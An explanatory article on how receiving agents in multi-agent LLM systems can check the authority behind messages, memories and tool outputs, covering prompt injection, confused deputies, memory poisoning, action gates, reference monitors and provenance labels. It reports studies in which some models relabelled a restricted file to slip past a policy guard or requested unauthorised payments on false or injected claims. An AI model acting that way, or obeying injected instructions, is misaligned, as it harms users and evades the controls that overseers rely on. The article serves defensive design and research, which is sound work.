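# Admission control on cross-agent state: how a receiving agent can verify the authority behind an input

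## What it means to check the authority behind an input

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, defines an AI agent as a large language model that plans a step, acts through whatever software tools it can call, observes the result and repeats. Reid and colleagues expect agents to deal increasingly with the agents of other organisations. Agents that work together read a good deal that other agents produced. Cross-agent state is anything one agent produced that another may read, store or act on: messages, tool outputs, memories and recommendations. An admission check decides whether the receiving agent may read such an input, store it, pass it on or use it for an action. The difficult part is checking authority, meaning the permission under which somebody produced the input or requested the action. That permission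 has to lead back to a principal entitled to give it. A principal is any person, agent or service that can hold credentials and grant or exercise permission.

### One refund request

Agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on order 81, stating that Alice approved refunds up to $200 for this order and that the refund tests passed. This example comes from *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026), which proposes a protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages, for attaching evidence to such statements. Without that evidence, B has only A's word. B would issue the refund even if A had read a web page or email with planted instructions (prompt injection), A's model had reported a failed tool call as a success, or another process had sent the message under A's name.

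B needs to know three things about the message, though people call all three "trust" in everyday speech. The message is authentic if it came from the stated sender and nobody altered it on the way. It has authority, in this case, if somebody entitled to approve refunds approved this one. It is true if its statements match the facts, such as the statement that the tests passed. A message can have any one of these properties without the other two.

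Suppose A signs the message with its own cryptographic key, but Alice has never heard of order 81 and the tests failed. The signature still verifies, though this shows only that the message is authentic. As Ghosh points out, a signature or a secure channel proves who sent a message, and the sender is the party whose statements are in doubt.

Now suppose that Alice did approve the refund and that A correctly reports that the tests failed, but a relay between A and B changes "failed" to "passed". B receives an altered message that contains a false statement, but Alice approved the refund requested in it.

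A message can be true without having any authority behind it. Suppose a stranger's process posts a message to agent B under agent A's name, saying that the tests passed and that Alice wrote that refunds up to $200 were fine. Both statements are true, but Alice packs boxes in the warehouse and nobody gave her the right to approve refunds, so B should refuse to pay.

The last case, "Alice approved it", is a statement of fact like the one about the tests, though it can look like authority. Even if it is true, B must still find out whether Alice was entitled to approve and whether her approval covers what A now requests. In Ghosh's version, Alice permits A to make refunds of up to $200 on order 81 only, for one hour, and A may not pass that permission on. Two hours later, it is still true that Alice approved refunds on order 81, but the permission has expired.

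A real approval can also be used to justify an action the person didn't approve, as Ghosh discovered while building the protocol. Agents name their own tool calls, so an agent could propose a harmless file read, name the call "refund-81-approved", get Alice to approve it, and then truthfully report that Alice approved "refund-81-approved". An early draft of the protocol accepted this. In another of Ghosh's cases, Alice approved a $5 refund, but the message was for $50. These are one developer's test cases, not incidents from a deployed system, but neither requires a forged signature or a false record.

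Other work from 2026 makes the same distinction. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that lets a tool call succeed only within a limited time after an authenticated message from a human user. Text claiming that the owner approved an action does not confer any authority. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) models tasks such as issuing a payment, with separate relations for who can deliver messages to whom, who can authorise the payment and who can execute it. Being able to message another agent does not give an agent the right to approve the payment or access to the payment tool. The model also separates the authority behind a claim from whether the claim is true. Each task has an authoritative state that the executing agent cannot observe directly, so the claim it receives may be wrong or out of date, for example if somebody already refunded order 81 this morning.

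### What agents pass to one another, and how it spreads

The refund request is a message, the simplest kind of cross-agent state. A message propagates when its receiver forwards or restates it. If B tells a payments agent that order 81 is ready for a refund, the payments agent may see no sign that the claim began with A. Ghosh describes how a false claim that one agent accepts becomes a premise for every agent downstream.

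A tool output is what a tool returns when called, such as the record for order 81 or the log of a test run. It becomes cross-agent state when one agent passes it to another. It propagates when a value in it is used in the next call, as when an account number in the order record becomes the destination of a refund. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on delegation between agents, explains that the result of each action is added to the model's context, and the model generates the next tool call from everything in that context, including retrieved documents and sub-agents' messages.

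Memories are what an agent stores for later tasks. A note such as "Alice lets A refund up to $200" may sit in a shared store for months and reach agents that never exchanged a message with A. Stored information often changes role as it spreads. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists some of these changes, such as when a memory becomes part of a profile, retrieved context becomes a step in a plan, a plan step becomes a tool argument, or one agent's local rule passes to another agent. Alice's one-hour approval of one order can thus become standing policy without anyone deciding that it should. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory in agents, warns that corrupt state can spread through a shared store faster than the checks on each agent can contain it, because every agent trusts the store. It proposes that a write to shared memory must preserve or narrow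 the scope of what it records and never silently widen it.

A recommendation is a conclusion or advice, such as "refund this customer" or "this supplier is safe". It propagates when the receiver adopts it as its own decision or uses it as a premise for the next one. Recommendations are hard to check because they often come without the evidence or authority they are based on. B could look up the event behind "the tests passed", but it can't tell from "refund this customer" whether A relied on Alice's approval, an angry email from the customer or another agent's recommendation.

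An input may therefore be admissible for one use but not another. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* gives the example of a memory that stays visible as background but cannot authorise an effect outside the system. Likewise, B can read A's claim about Alice, log it and send Alice a question without treating the claim as an approval.

### Why language models make the problem hard

Ordinary software also receives requests from untrusted senders, but it can cope by keeping commands and data apart. A parameterised database query has a fixed instruction with separate places for values, and the database never executes what a user types into those places. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that language models offer no such separation. A model takes in one stream of text and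 predicts the next token. David C's example is a recruitment tool whose developer instructs a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV that tells the model to approve it, and both instructions arrive in the same prompt.

The difficulty is greater between agents because the receiver's job is often to carry out another agent's instructions. Agent B exists to process refund requests, so it cannot adopt the rule that text from outside never contains commands.

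The other difficulty is that an agent decides what to do while it runs. A developer can read a conventional payments program and trace in advance how an input could reach the refund function. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, contrast such programs with agents, whose control flow is formed at run time from text that mixes instructions with observations. They imagine an assistant that prepares a report from approved records and delivers it to a named recipient. The assistant may process the records locally or send them to a hosted service. Either option completes the task, but permission to process the records locally does not include permission to send them elsewhere. Whoever grants the authority at the start cannot list the calls it should cover, because the agent has not yet chosen them.

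Zhou and Zhang conclude that information may properly influence a decision without granting any permission. A retrieved document can supply facts for the report, and a trusted directory can supply evidence of who the recipient is, but neither can approve a further disclosure. In the refund case, the order record can establish that the customer paid $120 but cannot approve the refund. Yet the order record, A's message and the standing instructions of B's operator are all in one context, and plain text doesn't reliably mark which of them may authorize an action and which may only inform the decision.

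Developers train models to rank operators' instructions above any text the models find in documents. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) credit such training with reducing how often models propose unauthorised actions. They would still not use it as the only check, because it yields compliance only with some probability and leaves no evidence of a decision for an auditor. David C thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy. The case for a separate check does not depend on that forecast, which concerns a fast-changing technology, because even a model that never mistook data for instructions could not tell from A's message alone whether Alice was entitled to approve refunds.

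### The confused deputy

The underlying failure is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about events that took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's system had a compiler in a directory called SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could give it the name of a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics on its own use to a file in SYSX, so the company gave it a licence to write files in that directory. The same directory held the billing records, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. A user learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which found a valid licence for SYSX and opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

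Hardy traced the accident to the compiler running with authority from two sources, the user who had invoked it and the company that had licensed it. It should have opened the user's file under the user's authority, but it had no way to express which authority it meant to use. The code had been correct until the compiler received its licence. Hardy found the obvious repairs inadequate. The compiler could not reject every file outside the user's own directory, because people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could not reject SYSX by name, because the name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access there. A ban on (SYSX)BILL would have left the other sensitive files exposed.

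Tymshare added a system call that let a program select one of its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the permission to use it. The user would hand the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and a user with no access to the billing records would have no capability for them to hand over.

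Surapani and colleagues give a hypothetical agent version. A user authorises an orchestrator, the agent that divides a task among others, to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains untrusted text that requests a payment. The orchestrator passes this request to a finance agent but omits the read-only limit. The finance agent calls the payment tool with a valid credential. The payment service authenticates the caller and executes the payment, with no way to detect that an email prompted the request or that the user had permitted only reading.

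The orchestrator's message to the finance agent was authentic, and the invoice may even have been genuine and the money owed. But nobody entitled to approve the payment had done so. Like the compiler, the finance agent applies its own credential to somebody else's request.

Surapani and colleagues think three differences from the Tymshare case make the problem worse for agents. The compiler followed fixed code, whereas a model's choice depends on its prompt and may vary between runs. The authority behind an agent's call is spread across users, operators, other agents and services. And Hardy's user named a file in an explicit request, while an attacker's request reaches the agent inside a document, an email or a tool response. David C borrows Hardy's term to call language models "inherently confusable" deputies, arguing that designers can fix the classical flaw but can only reduce the risk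 and impact of this one.

To catch the invoice payment, a checker would use two records. The delegation record tracks permission as it passes from one principal to the next, and the provenance record tracks where an input came from and what it was derived from. Surapani and colleagues place the decision at the tool call, where both records apply to the same action. Here the delegation record would show that the user had granted only read access, which is reason enough to refuse the payment. If the user had instead allowed the orchestrator to pay invoices, the delegation record would give no reason to refuse, and only the provenance record would show that an outsider had chosen the payee.

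### Why filtering the text does not settle it

Blocking inputs that look malicious does not check the authority behind them. David C is wary of filters that look for known bad phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can rephrase without limit, and recommends more effort on safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do. A better filter might catch some of the rephrased attacks, but even one that caught every malicious phrase would still pass "refund $120 on order 81", because the words contain nothing malicious. It would also have passed (SYSX)BILL, which was a valid file name.

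Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, make the point with an instruction to delete a particular file. The words are the same when a user wants a cleanup and when an attacker wants to destroy data. Block the phrase and the cleanup fails; allow it and the attack succeeds. They therefore treat security as a relation between an action and its context, and they define that context as the user's prompt, the actions and observations so far, the agent's memory, the state of the environment, the sources that are authenticated at that moment, and a graph of which source may access or influence which. An action is secure only if four conditions hold at once:

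- the agent is pursuing an authorised objective;
- the action serves that objective;
- the instruction came from an authenticated source;
- the flow of information respects the permissions in the graph.

B cannot determine any of these from the wording of an input. The framework specifies what information a check needs but not how to get it. Siu and colleagues assume "oracle functions" that supply this information, including one that would identify the input that led the model to a given action, and they concede that perfect versions may not exist. Their condition on sources is also too weak for the refund case. Agent A could well count as an authenticated source, in which case B would have to rely on the objective and the permission graph to discover that A has no right to order refunds.

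There is some evidence that plausible requests are more dangerous than crude ones. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a benchmark that compared a crude injected command with a version that presented the same dangerous action as necessary for the user's task. With the plausible version, glm-4.7 attempted the unauthorised call in 100% of trials, up from 28%. The rate rose from zero to 57% for gemma-3-12b-it and from 3% to 46% for mistral-large, on samples of 46 to 74. For Latam-GPT, tested in Spanish, it fell from 24% to 4%, possibly because the test set-up limited what the model could do. The benchmark counted attempts in a sandbox and did not measure how many such requests a filter would have missed. Still, the results suggest that attackers have good reason to make their requests look like ordinary work.

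Software that checks the form of a request has the same limitation as software that checks its wording. A tool's schema can reject a malformed account number, but it cannot determine whether a well-formed one belongs to somebody the merchant meant to pay. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of three packages for building agents, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three limit which tools an agent can call, but by default none checks the values in each call against a policy and refuses the call if they fail. In a trial with a mock payments system, LangChain's default behaviour changed the payout account to the attacker's. The audit is one independent researcher's reading of particular versions, and developers can add the missing check themselves. If they don't, a refund tool built with these packages will accept $120, order 81 and any correctly formatted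 destination account, whoever supplied them.

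## Where to put the check and what it must not depend on

A developer can run an admission check when an agent writes something to a shared store, when another agent reads it, or when an agent is about to act on it. Suppose agent A stores the note "Alice lets A refund up to $200". A write check could reject the note because A has no right to record permissions. A read check could withhold it from an agent that works for a different merchant. A check before the refund could block a payment on order 95 because Alice's permission covered only order 81. A write check can't catch a message sent directly from one agent to another, because the message never enters the store.

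### Checking what agents write

Builders often leave out the check on writes. *Always-On Agents* surveyed 435 works and found 269 on retrieval but only 87 that touch on validating a record before it becomes usable. Most of those 87 only filter what an agent retrieves. A typical vector store, a database that looks up text by similarity of meaning, makes every new entry available immediately. The survey proposes quarantining new entries until a check confirms that their authority is current and their provenance is trusted.

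Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBoard*, describe a working write check. Their agents do not talk to one another. Each agent proposes edits to one shared, structured document, and only a program called the kernel, which contains no language model, can change that document. At the start of a task, a model called the Architect turns the user's request into a blueprint, which sets out the document's fields, their types and which fields each agent may write. The kernel then tests every proposed edit:

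1. The edit must have the right format and use a permitted operation. Deletion is off by default.
2. The agent's write permissions must cover every field that the edit touches.
3. The edit must apply without error to a temporary copy of the document.
4. The resulting copy must satisfy the blueprint's rules on structure and content.

If the edit passes, the kernel commits it. Otherwise the kernel logs the edit with the reason for rejection and leaves the document unchanged. An agent that extracts claims from sources can add a draft claim but cannot mark it as verified, because only the verifying agent may write to the status field.

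To test the kernel, Zhang and colleagues injected 200 faults of each kind into PatchBoard and into two versions of shared memory without it. The table gives the share of faults that got into the shared state.

| Fault | Plain shared memory | Structured shared memory | PatchBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed edit | 81% | 23% | 0% |
| Wrong field or type | 76% | 18% | 0% |
| Unauthorised write | 68% | 52% | 0% |
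| False claim | 70% | 66% | 43% |

Structure alone kept out most malformed edits but only about half of the unauthorised ones. PatchBoard's zeros show that the kernel works as designed. The 43% is more informative, because a false claim can be correctly formatted and come from an agent authorised to make it. In a separate test on answering questions from documents, a rival system without the kernel made the fewest unsupported claims. Agents could still get work done with the kernel in place. On simulated household tasks, PatchBoard completed 533 of 630 episodes, and the better of two rival systems completed 388.

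PatchBoard's permissions also come from a weak source, a blueprint written by a model. The kernel checks that the blueprint is well formed, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an overly permissive one weakens the separation between agents. An accepted edit shows that the blueprint assigned a field to an agent, but not that Alice, or anybody else entitled to decide, agreed to what the agent wrote there.

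Even a sound write check cannot cover every later use of the stored value. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, define write authorisation as a test of the source and the policy at the time of writing. They argue that using the value in an action requires further checks on its factual basis and on the permission to act.

### Checking what agents read

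By the time an agent reads an entry, the system can identify who wants it and for what task. Lin and colleagues give the example of a former policy that is relevant to a historical audit but unfit to guide today's work. They also describe MemLeak, an experiment in which agents disclosed one synthetic user's memories to another because retrieval searched all users' entries together. Checking who owned each retrieved entry was enough to block this route.

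A read check keeps a bad entry out of the model's context, where it could influence every later step. But the entry stays in the store, so the filter has to catch it on every retrieval. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures what a system loses by filtering only at retrieval. The attacker plants memories that resemble useful experience and waits for other agents to pick them up. The paper compares a retrieval filter with a system of four checks: at writing, at retrieval, when a private memory moves into the shared store, and when another agent reuses a memory. Both versions score risk in the same way. In a test based on choosing actions in simulated apps, the four checks raised the defence's success rate from 65.0% to 88.4% and cut the rate of successful attacks through retrieved memories from 21.6% to 0.1%.

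These gains probably overstate what a deployed guard would achieve, because the guard used the benchmark's reference answers to determine whether each task had succeeded, then adjusted its trust in the memories the agents had used. The comparison is better evidence for having several checks than for the size of the benefit.

An agent can also act on an outdated conclusion even when all the information it reads is current. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026) describes how this happens when an agent inherits a plan that another agent made from an older requirement. A check that compares the agent's copy of the requirement with the latest version passes because that copy is current. In 30 workflows, each with five agents and a revision after planning, an executing agent with only this check followed the outdated plan every time. The paper's alternative traces the plan back to its recorded inputs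 just before a protected action, asks each input's owner for the current version and allows one new plan. It completed all 30 workflows correctly, but application code must supply the links between plans and inputs.

### Checking at the point of action

An action gate is code outside the model that must approve a tool call before it takes effect. Unlike the earlier checks, the gate has the final values in the call, in this case $120, order 81 and a particular destination account.

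The facts can still change between the agent's decision and the effect. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and Yao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that decides to promote a data snapshot after reading that it passed validation. Before the promotion, the snapshot's version number may change because of an audit update, which doesn't affect its eligibility, or because of a failed validation, which makes it ineligible. A gate that compares version numbers stops the promotion in both cases, while a gate that tests eligibility at the moment of the write stops it only after the failed validation.

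*Kairos* (2026) explains that a system can apply a file change before the check finishes, using a copy that only the agent sees, and discard the copy if the check fails. A message to an outside party can't be undone once sent, so the check has to finish first.

An action gate cannot prevent harm that involves no tool call, such as a bad recommendation to a person. It may also miss a bad choice among permitted actions. If Alice lets B refund any of three customers and a planted memory leads B to refund the wrong one, the refund is within B's permission. The gate can trace a request to its source only if somebody recorded that source earlier, which is a good reason to check writes too. Still, a builder who can add only one check should put it at the action gate, because both stored memories and direct messages must pass through the gate before they can cause a payment.

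### Leaving no route around the check

Complete mediation means that every attempt at a protected action goes through the check. Computer security has long required this of a reference monitor, the component that decides whether to allow each access. The other two classical requirements are that nobody can tamper with the monitor and that its behaviour can be analysed and tested. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a monitor that aims to meet all three. It is the only connection between the model and the tool server, it runs in a separate process, and it applies fixed rules that the agent cannot edit.

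Whether a monitor is the only connection depends on the deployment. Suppose B's gate checks every call to the refund tool, but B can also run shell commands and read the file that holds the payment provider's key. B could contact the provider directly, and the gate would never run. *Kairos* makes a similar objection to monitors that handle tool calls, since they receive only the actions an agent declares. Its own monitor sits on the host computer, and an isolation layer sends all the agent's input and output through it. This blocks routes around the monitor, but the monitor can only approximate where a request came from, so a yes-or-no decision will sometimes refuse legitimate work or allow an attack.

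*Agenra* (2026) proposes a language for authorisation policies and states what an application must guarantee for its monitor to work. Tools must have only the effects they declare. The agent may request actions but may not change the policy or issue approvals. Every relevant message, write and delegation must pass through a checked point. Even then, the monitor can enforce only the rules that someone has written.

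Some rules require the monitor to keep its own records. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) contrasts a cap on each transfer, which a monitor can apply by reading the request, with rules that depend on earlier transfers or a shared budget. If the agents kept the running total, an agent could appear to stay within budget by changing it.

### Keeping the records out of the agents' reach

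*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) treats the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything and puts the enforcement code entirely outside it. That separation achieves little if the code looks up permissions in a record the agent can change.

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026), the first preprint from the POLIS research programme, tested this weakness. In each simulated task, a planning agent at organisation Alpha holds a restricted file. The planner can give the work to a specialist at Alpha or to one at organisation Beta, and choosing Beta often brings a higher payoff. The planner may send the file to Beta only if it obtains approval or, in some tasks, uses an authorised procedure to remove the sensitive content.

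The simulation stores this restriction twice. The root policy is the original rule, which the planner cannot edit. The visible policy is a working copy that parts of the system consult. In 96 of the scenarios for each guard, an ordinary operation such as relabelling the file could make the visible policy allow a transfer that the root policy still forbade. The guard that checked the visible policy let forbidden transfers through in 22 of these episodes. The guard that checked the root policy and any genuine approval let none through.

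The two guards ran on matched scenarios, and the root policy did better in all 22 cases where their results differed. If the guards were equally good, each difference would be like a coin toss, and the probability of all 22 going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)²², or about one in two million.

This does not show how often real guards have the flaw, because Abdullah X built it in on purpose. The experiment tested whether models would use the loophole when nobody suggested it, and the results depended heavily on the model. DeepSeek V3.2 committed 18 of the 22 violations, Mistral Small 4 committed the other four, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 Mini committed none. In one transcript, DeepSeek V3.2 identified that the policy blocked the more valuable route, relabelled the file and sent it to Beta. The planner's instructions specified which policy the guard checked, so models without that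 information might find the loophole less often.

A written rule prevented violations as well as the better guard did. When the prompt explained in detail that relabelling, summarising or translating a file does not lift its restrictions, the planner committed no violations in 384 episodes. The root-policy guard also allowed none in 384, but it had to block forbidden actions that the planner attempted in 51 of those episodes. In 44 of the 51, the planner went on to finish the task legitimately. Unlike the prompt, the guard did not depend on the models' obedience. Abdullah X calculates that zero violations in 384 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, so neither result proves perfect safety.

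### Separating messages, approvals and actions

A gate also needs a definition of sufficient approval. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* represents communication, authorisation and execution as three separate graphs. For each protected action, the authorisation graph lists the groups of principals whose joint approval is enough. The execution graph also records whether the tool checks a proof of approval before carrying out an action. Complete mediation requires that check on every link to a protected action.

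A proof consists of signed statements, and the tool accepts it only if it passes three tests:

- **Binding:** the statements cover this claim, action, object, version and scope.
- **Freshness:** the proof is within its time limits.
- **Qualified signers:** the signers include every member of at least one approved group.

For an action *x* and a proof π, the rule is:

Verify(π) = 1 if Bind(π) ∧ Fresh(π) ∧ (some Q in 𝒬ₓ satisfies Q ⊆ S(π)), and 0 otherwise.

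Here 𝒬ₓ is the collection of approved groups, and S(π) is the set of distinct principals with authentic signatures on the proof, so two signatures from Alice count as one signer. Binding would prevent someone from using Alice's approval of a $5 refund to obtain $50. Freshness concerns the age of the proof, so a recent proof can still support a claim that is no longer true.

The authority cut is the smallest number of principals that an attacker must compromise to produce a valid proof of a false claim:

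κ(*x*) = the smallest |Q| among the groups Q in 𝒬ₓ.

If Alice alone can approve a refund, the only group is {Alice} and the cut is 1. If any two of Alice, Bruno and Chen must approve, the groups are {Alice, Bruno}, {Alice, Chen} and {Bruno, Chen}. Each has two members, so the cut is 2. An emergency rule that lets a director approve alone would bring the cut back to 1, however strict the ordinary procedure is.

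The number is meaningful only if the principals control their credentials independently and the honest ones refuse to sign unsupported claims. If Alice's and Bruno's keys sit on the same server, one break-in may give an attacker both signatures. The cut also doesn't measure how persuasive a message is or how readily an agent acts on it.

### What models request and what tools carry out

The experiments in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* used pairs of synthetic tasks. Both tasks in a pair gave the agent the same claim, for example that an expense had been approved, but the claim was true in only one of them.

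In one experiment, each of four models faced 240 cases with a false claim and an invalid proof. Nemotron 3 Super 120B requested the protected action in 52.1% of cases, Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%, GPT-5.4 in 0.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. The tool gate refused all 257 requests because it is designed to reject every invalid proof, but the request rates show how much some systems would depend on it. After each refusal, the agent received an accurate record and chose a safe next step, which shows only that the agents could use the right answer once they had it.

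Models can notice only the defects that appear in their text. They can read a date in the prompt, but an invalid signature may be detectable only by the tool. Of ten kinds of defective proof tested, only the reuse of an outdated proof substantially reduced requests in at least three models. The reductions were 73.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 40.0 for Claude, 33.3 for Nemotron and 3.3 for Llama.

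Another experiment used 60 pairs of tasks and varied the prompt's description of a claim's source. The table shows how often each model requested the action when the claim was false and when it was true.

| Information about the source | Claude: false / true | Nemotron: false / true | Llama: false / true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned | 0% / 0% | 50.0% / 56.7% | 98.3% / 95.0% |
| Wording that asserts authority | 0% / 0% | 50.0% / 46.7% | 98.3% / 98.3% |
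| Verified identity | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 98.3% / 98.3% |
| Outdated or out of scope | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 46.7% / 48.3% |
| Metadata that grants no authority | 0% / 0% | 83.3% / 83.3% | 95.0% / 98.3% |

Information about the source changed how often Nemotron and Llama acted, but not how well they told true claims from false ones. They could not have done better, because the true and false versions of each task looked identical. Irrelevant metadata also made Nemotron more willing to act, which should worry builders. In an earlier experiment on 24 tasks, combining a verified identity with delegated approval raised requests on false claims by 33 to 42 percentage points for Claude and 33 to 38 for Nemotron. Requests on true claims rose by similar amounts.

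When a message's final wording stayed the same, its route had little measurable effect, and none of 27 comparisons met the researchers' threshold for a large effect. When relays could rewrite the message, the results varied by model. Under one approval policy, switching from one route to another reduced the rate of executed actions on false claims by 33.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and raised it by 6.7 points for Llama. The routes differed in several ways, so these figures do not isolate the effect of adding another relay.

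The gate offers no protection once an attacker controls enough signers. In a test of 80 tasks with Llama, no false claim led to a completed action while the number of compromised signers was below the authority cut, but every false claim did once the number reached it. Only Llama's results counted, because Claude and Nemotron had failed a preliminary behaviour check, which could exclude a model for being cautious. The researchers also discarded an experiment meant to combine all three graphs, after finding malformed messages between the agents. The 100% figure therefore describes one compliant model in a controlled setting, but the weakness in the gate does not depend on the model. If Alice and Bruno both sign a false statement that order 81 qualifies for a refund, the proof passes, and nothing in the test looks up the order.

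## Choosing what a label records

B's gate at the refund tool can test only the information that reaches it, so it can't enforce Alice's $200 limit if a relay drops that limit from the request. A label is machine-readable data that carries such facts with an input. Its designer has to choose which facts to include and who may write each one.

### Fields for the refund request

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), which uses a programming language's rules to restrict agents, defines its labels by two questions, "who may observe this data?" and "what sources influenced this data?" The refund request raises several more questions. The table below adapts an example message from Ghosh. In that example, a service outside A's control, called the signer, logs A's actions and holds the signing keys.

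| Field | Question | Value for the refund | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer | Which agent made this? | Agent A, in one particular run | A, but the signer refuses a false name |
| Sources | What does the message rely on? | Log records of Alice's approval and the test run | The signer writes the records; A chooses which to send |
| Authorising principal | Who permitted the action? | Alice | The signer, from Alice's answer |
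| Permitted use | What does the permission cover? | Refunds by A of up to $200 on order 81; A may not pass it on | The signer, on terms that Alice approved |
| Audience | Who may act on the message? | Agent B | A |
| Expiry | When does the permission end? | After one hour | The signer, on terms that Alice approved |
| Verification status | Has anyone but the producer confirmed each statement? | Approval: yes. Tests: no, if only A reported the result | B, after checking the records |

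B needs the last column as much as the values, because A can write anything in a field it controls. Ghosh's log marks each tool result as either reported by the agent or run and recorded by a separate service. B reads this mark only from a field that the signer sets, so B ignores the stronger mark if A writes it into its own report.

Even when every record in the sources field is genuine, the field may be incomplete, because A chooses which records to send. A can leave out the angry email that prompted the refund, so the field can prove that Alice's approval exists but not that nothing else influenced the request.

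Both agents must also read the fields the same way. In Ghosh's format, $120 is 12000, a whole number of cents, and B's software rejects 120.0 or "120" in quotation marks. The name of the request type includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the document that defines its fields, so the name no longer matches if somebody edits that document.

*LDP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes a protocol through which agents delegate tasks. Each result carries a label with the name of the agent that produced it, the model version, a confidence score and a verification status. In the example record, the confidence score is 0.84, based on "self-report", and the verification status is "passed". The record doesn't name who verified the result or anyone who authorised the task.

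A follow-up by Prakash (2026), *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, fills part of this gap. It adds a list of the agents that handled a result and separates results checked by their producer from those checked by another agent, a tool or a person. It also marks whether an agent's quality score came from the agent itself, observed performance, a third party or an outside benchmark. These distinctions help only if a safeguard stops agents from writing "human-verified" on their own work, and the follow-up does not build one.

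### Ordered levels of integrity

An integrity level ranks an input by how far a receiver may rely on it. The mathematics comes from work on secrecy. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, assigned information to classes and wrote A → B if information in class A may flow into class B. The relation must satisfy three conditions:

- A → A for every class.
- If A → B and B → C, then A → C.
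- If A → B and B → A, then A and B are the same class.

Military secrecy levels form a single line, from unclassified through confidential and secret to top secret, but other orderings branch. Denning imagined a system with medical, financial and criminal records, where medical information may enter only files that carry the medical mark. A file with only the medical mark ranks neither above nor below one with only the financial mark. In a lattice, any two classes have a lowest class into which information from both may flow, and a system can use that class to label content that combines them.

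The direction reverses for integrity, because the danger is that bad information will flow into something important. Young's lecture *Modeling Integrity* credits Ken Biba with three integrity policies in 1977, of which only "strict integrity" had much lasting influence. Under that policy, a program may read information only at its own level or above, and write only at its own level or below. If the merchant's payment records rank above incoming email, a program at the records' level cannot read the email, and a program at the email's level cannot change the records.

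Biba's other two policies let a program read anything but differ in what they assume about bad input, according to lecture slides from Purdue University. The low-water-mark policy assumes that bad input may contaminate a program, so when a program at level i(s) reads an object at level i(o), its level becomes min(i(s), i(o)). The ring policy keeps levels fixed because it assumes that programs process bad input correctly. That assumption would be wrong for agent B, which is vulnerable to prompt injection.

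### Permission and reliability need separate fields

Alice either permitted a $120 refund on order 81 or did not, whereas B's confidence that A's test report is correct could be 60% or 99%. Permissions can be broader or narrower; for example, a limit of $500 on any order includes everything that a limit of $200 on order 81 allows. But each limit either allows a given request or does not.

A single "trust" score combines how reliable a claim is with whether it authorizes an action. Suppose B pays whenever the score exceeds 0.8. The merchant's own database is very reliable, so a note in it that the customer wants a refund might score 0.95 and trigger a payment that nobody approved. If five more agents report the customer's request, B has better reason to believe it, which makes the mistaken payment more likely even though B has no more permission to pay.

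B may be unsure whether Alice approved. That is doubt about a fact, so the gate should settle it by checking the record of her approval, not by treating a 90% chance of approval as partial permission.

Ray's (2018) lecture slides on computer security describe a similar problem with secrecy and integrity. Secrecy rules let information move only up a ranking, and integrity rules let it move only down. If one ranking has to serve both purposes, information can't move between levels at all. Ray recommends independent labels. Denning had already shown how to keep two orderings in one label. In Denning's example, a military system gave each file both a secrecy level and a set of project categories, and compared the two parts separately. A refund label can likewise hold a reliability grade for each statement and a list of permitted actions. B then requires both a valid permission and good enough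 evidence, and more of one can't make up for a lack of the other.

### Five ways to carry a label

The easiest label to add is a tag in the text, such as "source: payments team, verified", but anyone whose words reach the prompt can write one. In the experiments on claims and approvals described earlier, even metadata that granted no authority made one model more willing to act.

Structured metadata puts the same facts in separate fields that ordinary software can read. When Prakash added a budget, a deadline and other terms to a task message, it grew from 972 to 1,497 bytes, and checking the deadline and budget took less than a microsecond. The sender still fills in the fields, so a dishonest sender can enter false values.

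The program that runs an agent can instead keep the labels itself, out of the model's reach. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that marks each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records which users may read it. Before a consequential tool call, FIDES checks these labels against a policy. With suitable policies, it stopped every prompt injection attack in AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks for agents. With the policy checks switched off, the system's other additions to a basic agent reduced task completion by 6.3%.

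FIDES depends on somebody labelling the tools' outputs correctly. In systems of this type, labels can also spread too widely. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that nobody can yet trace which inputs shaped a model's output, so the runtime has to assume that all of them did. Eventually every piece of data may carry every label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that authenticated provenance, such as a maintainer's signature on documentation, might justify narrower labels. An "untrusted" label cannot record that Alice approved one refund. *SPA* (2026), a paper on protecting agents that keep memories between tasks, notes that some systems add richer provenance and authorisation data for such purposes.

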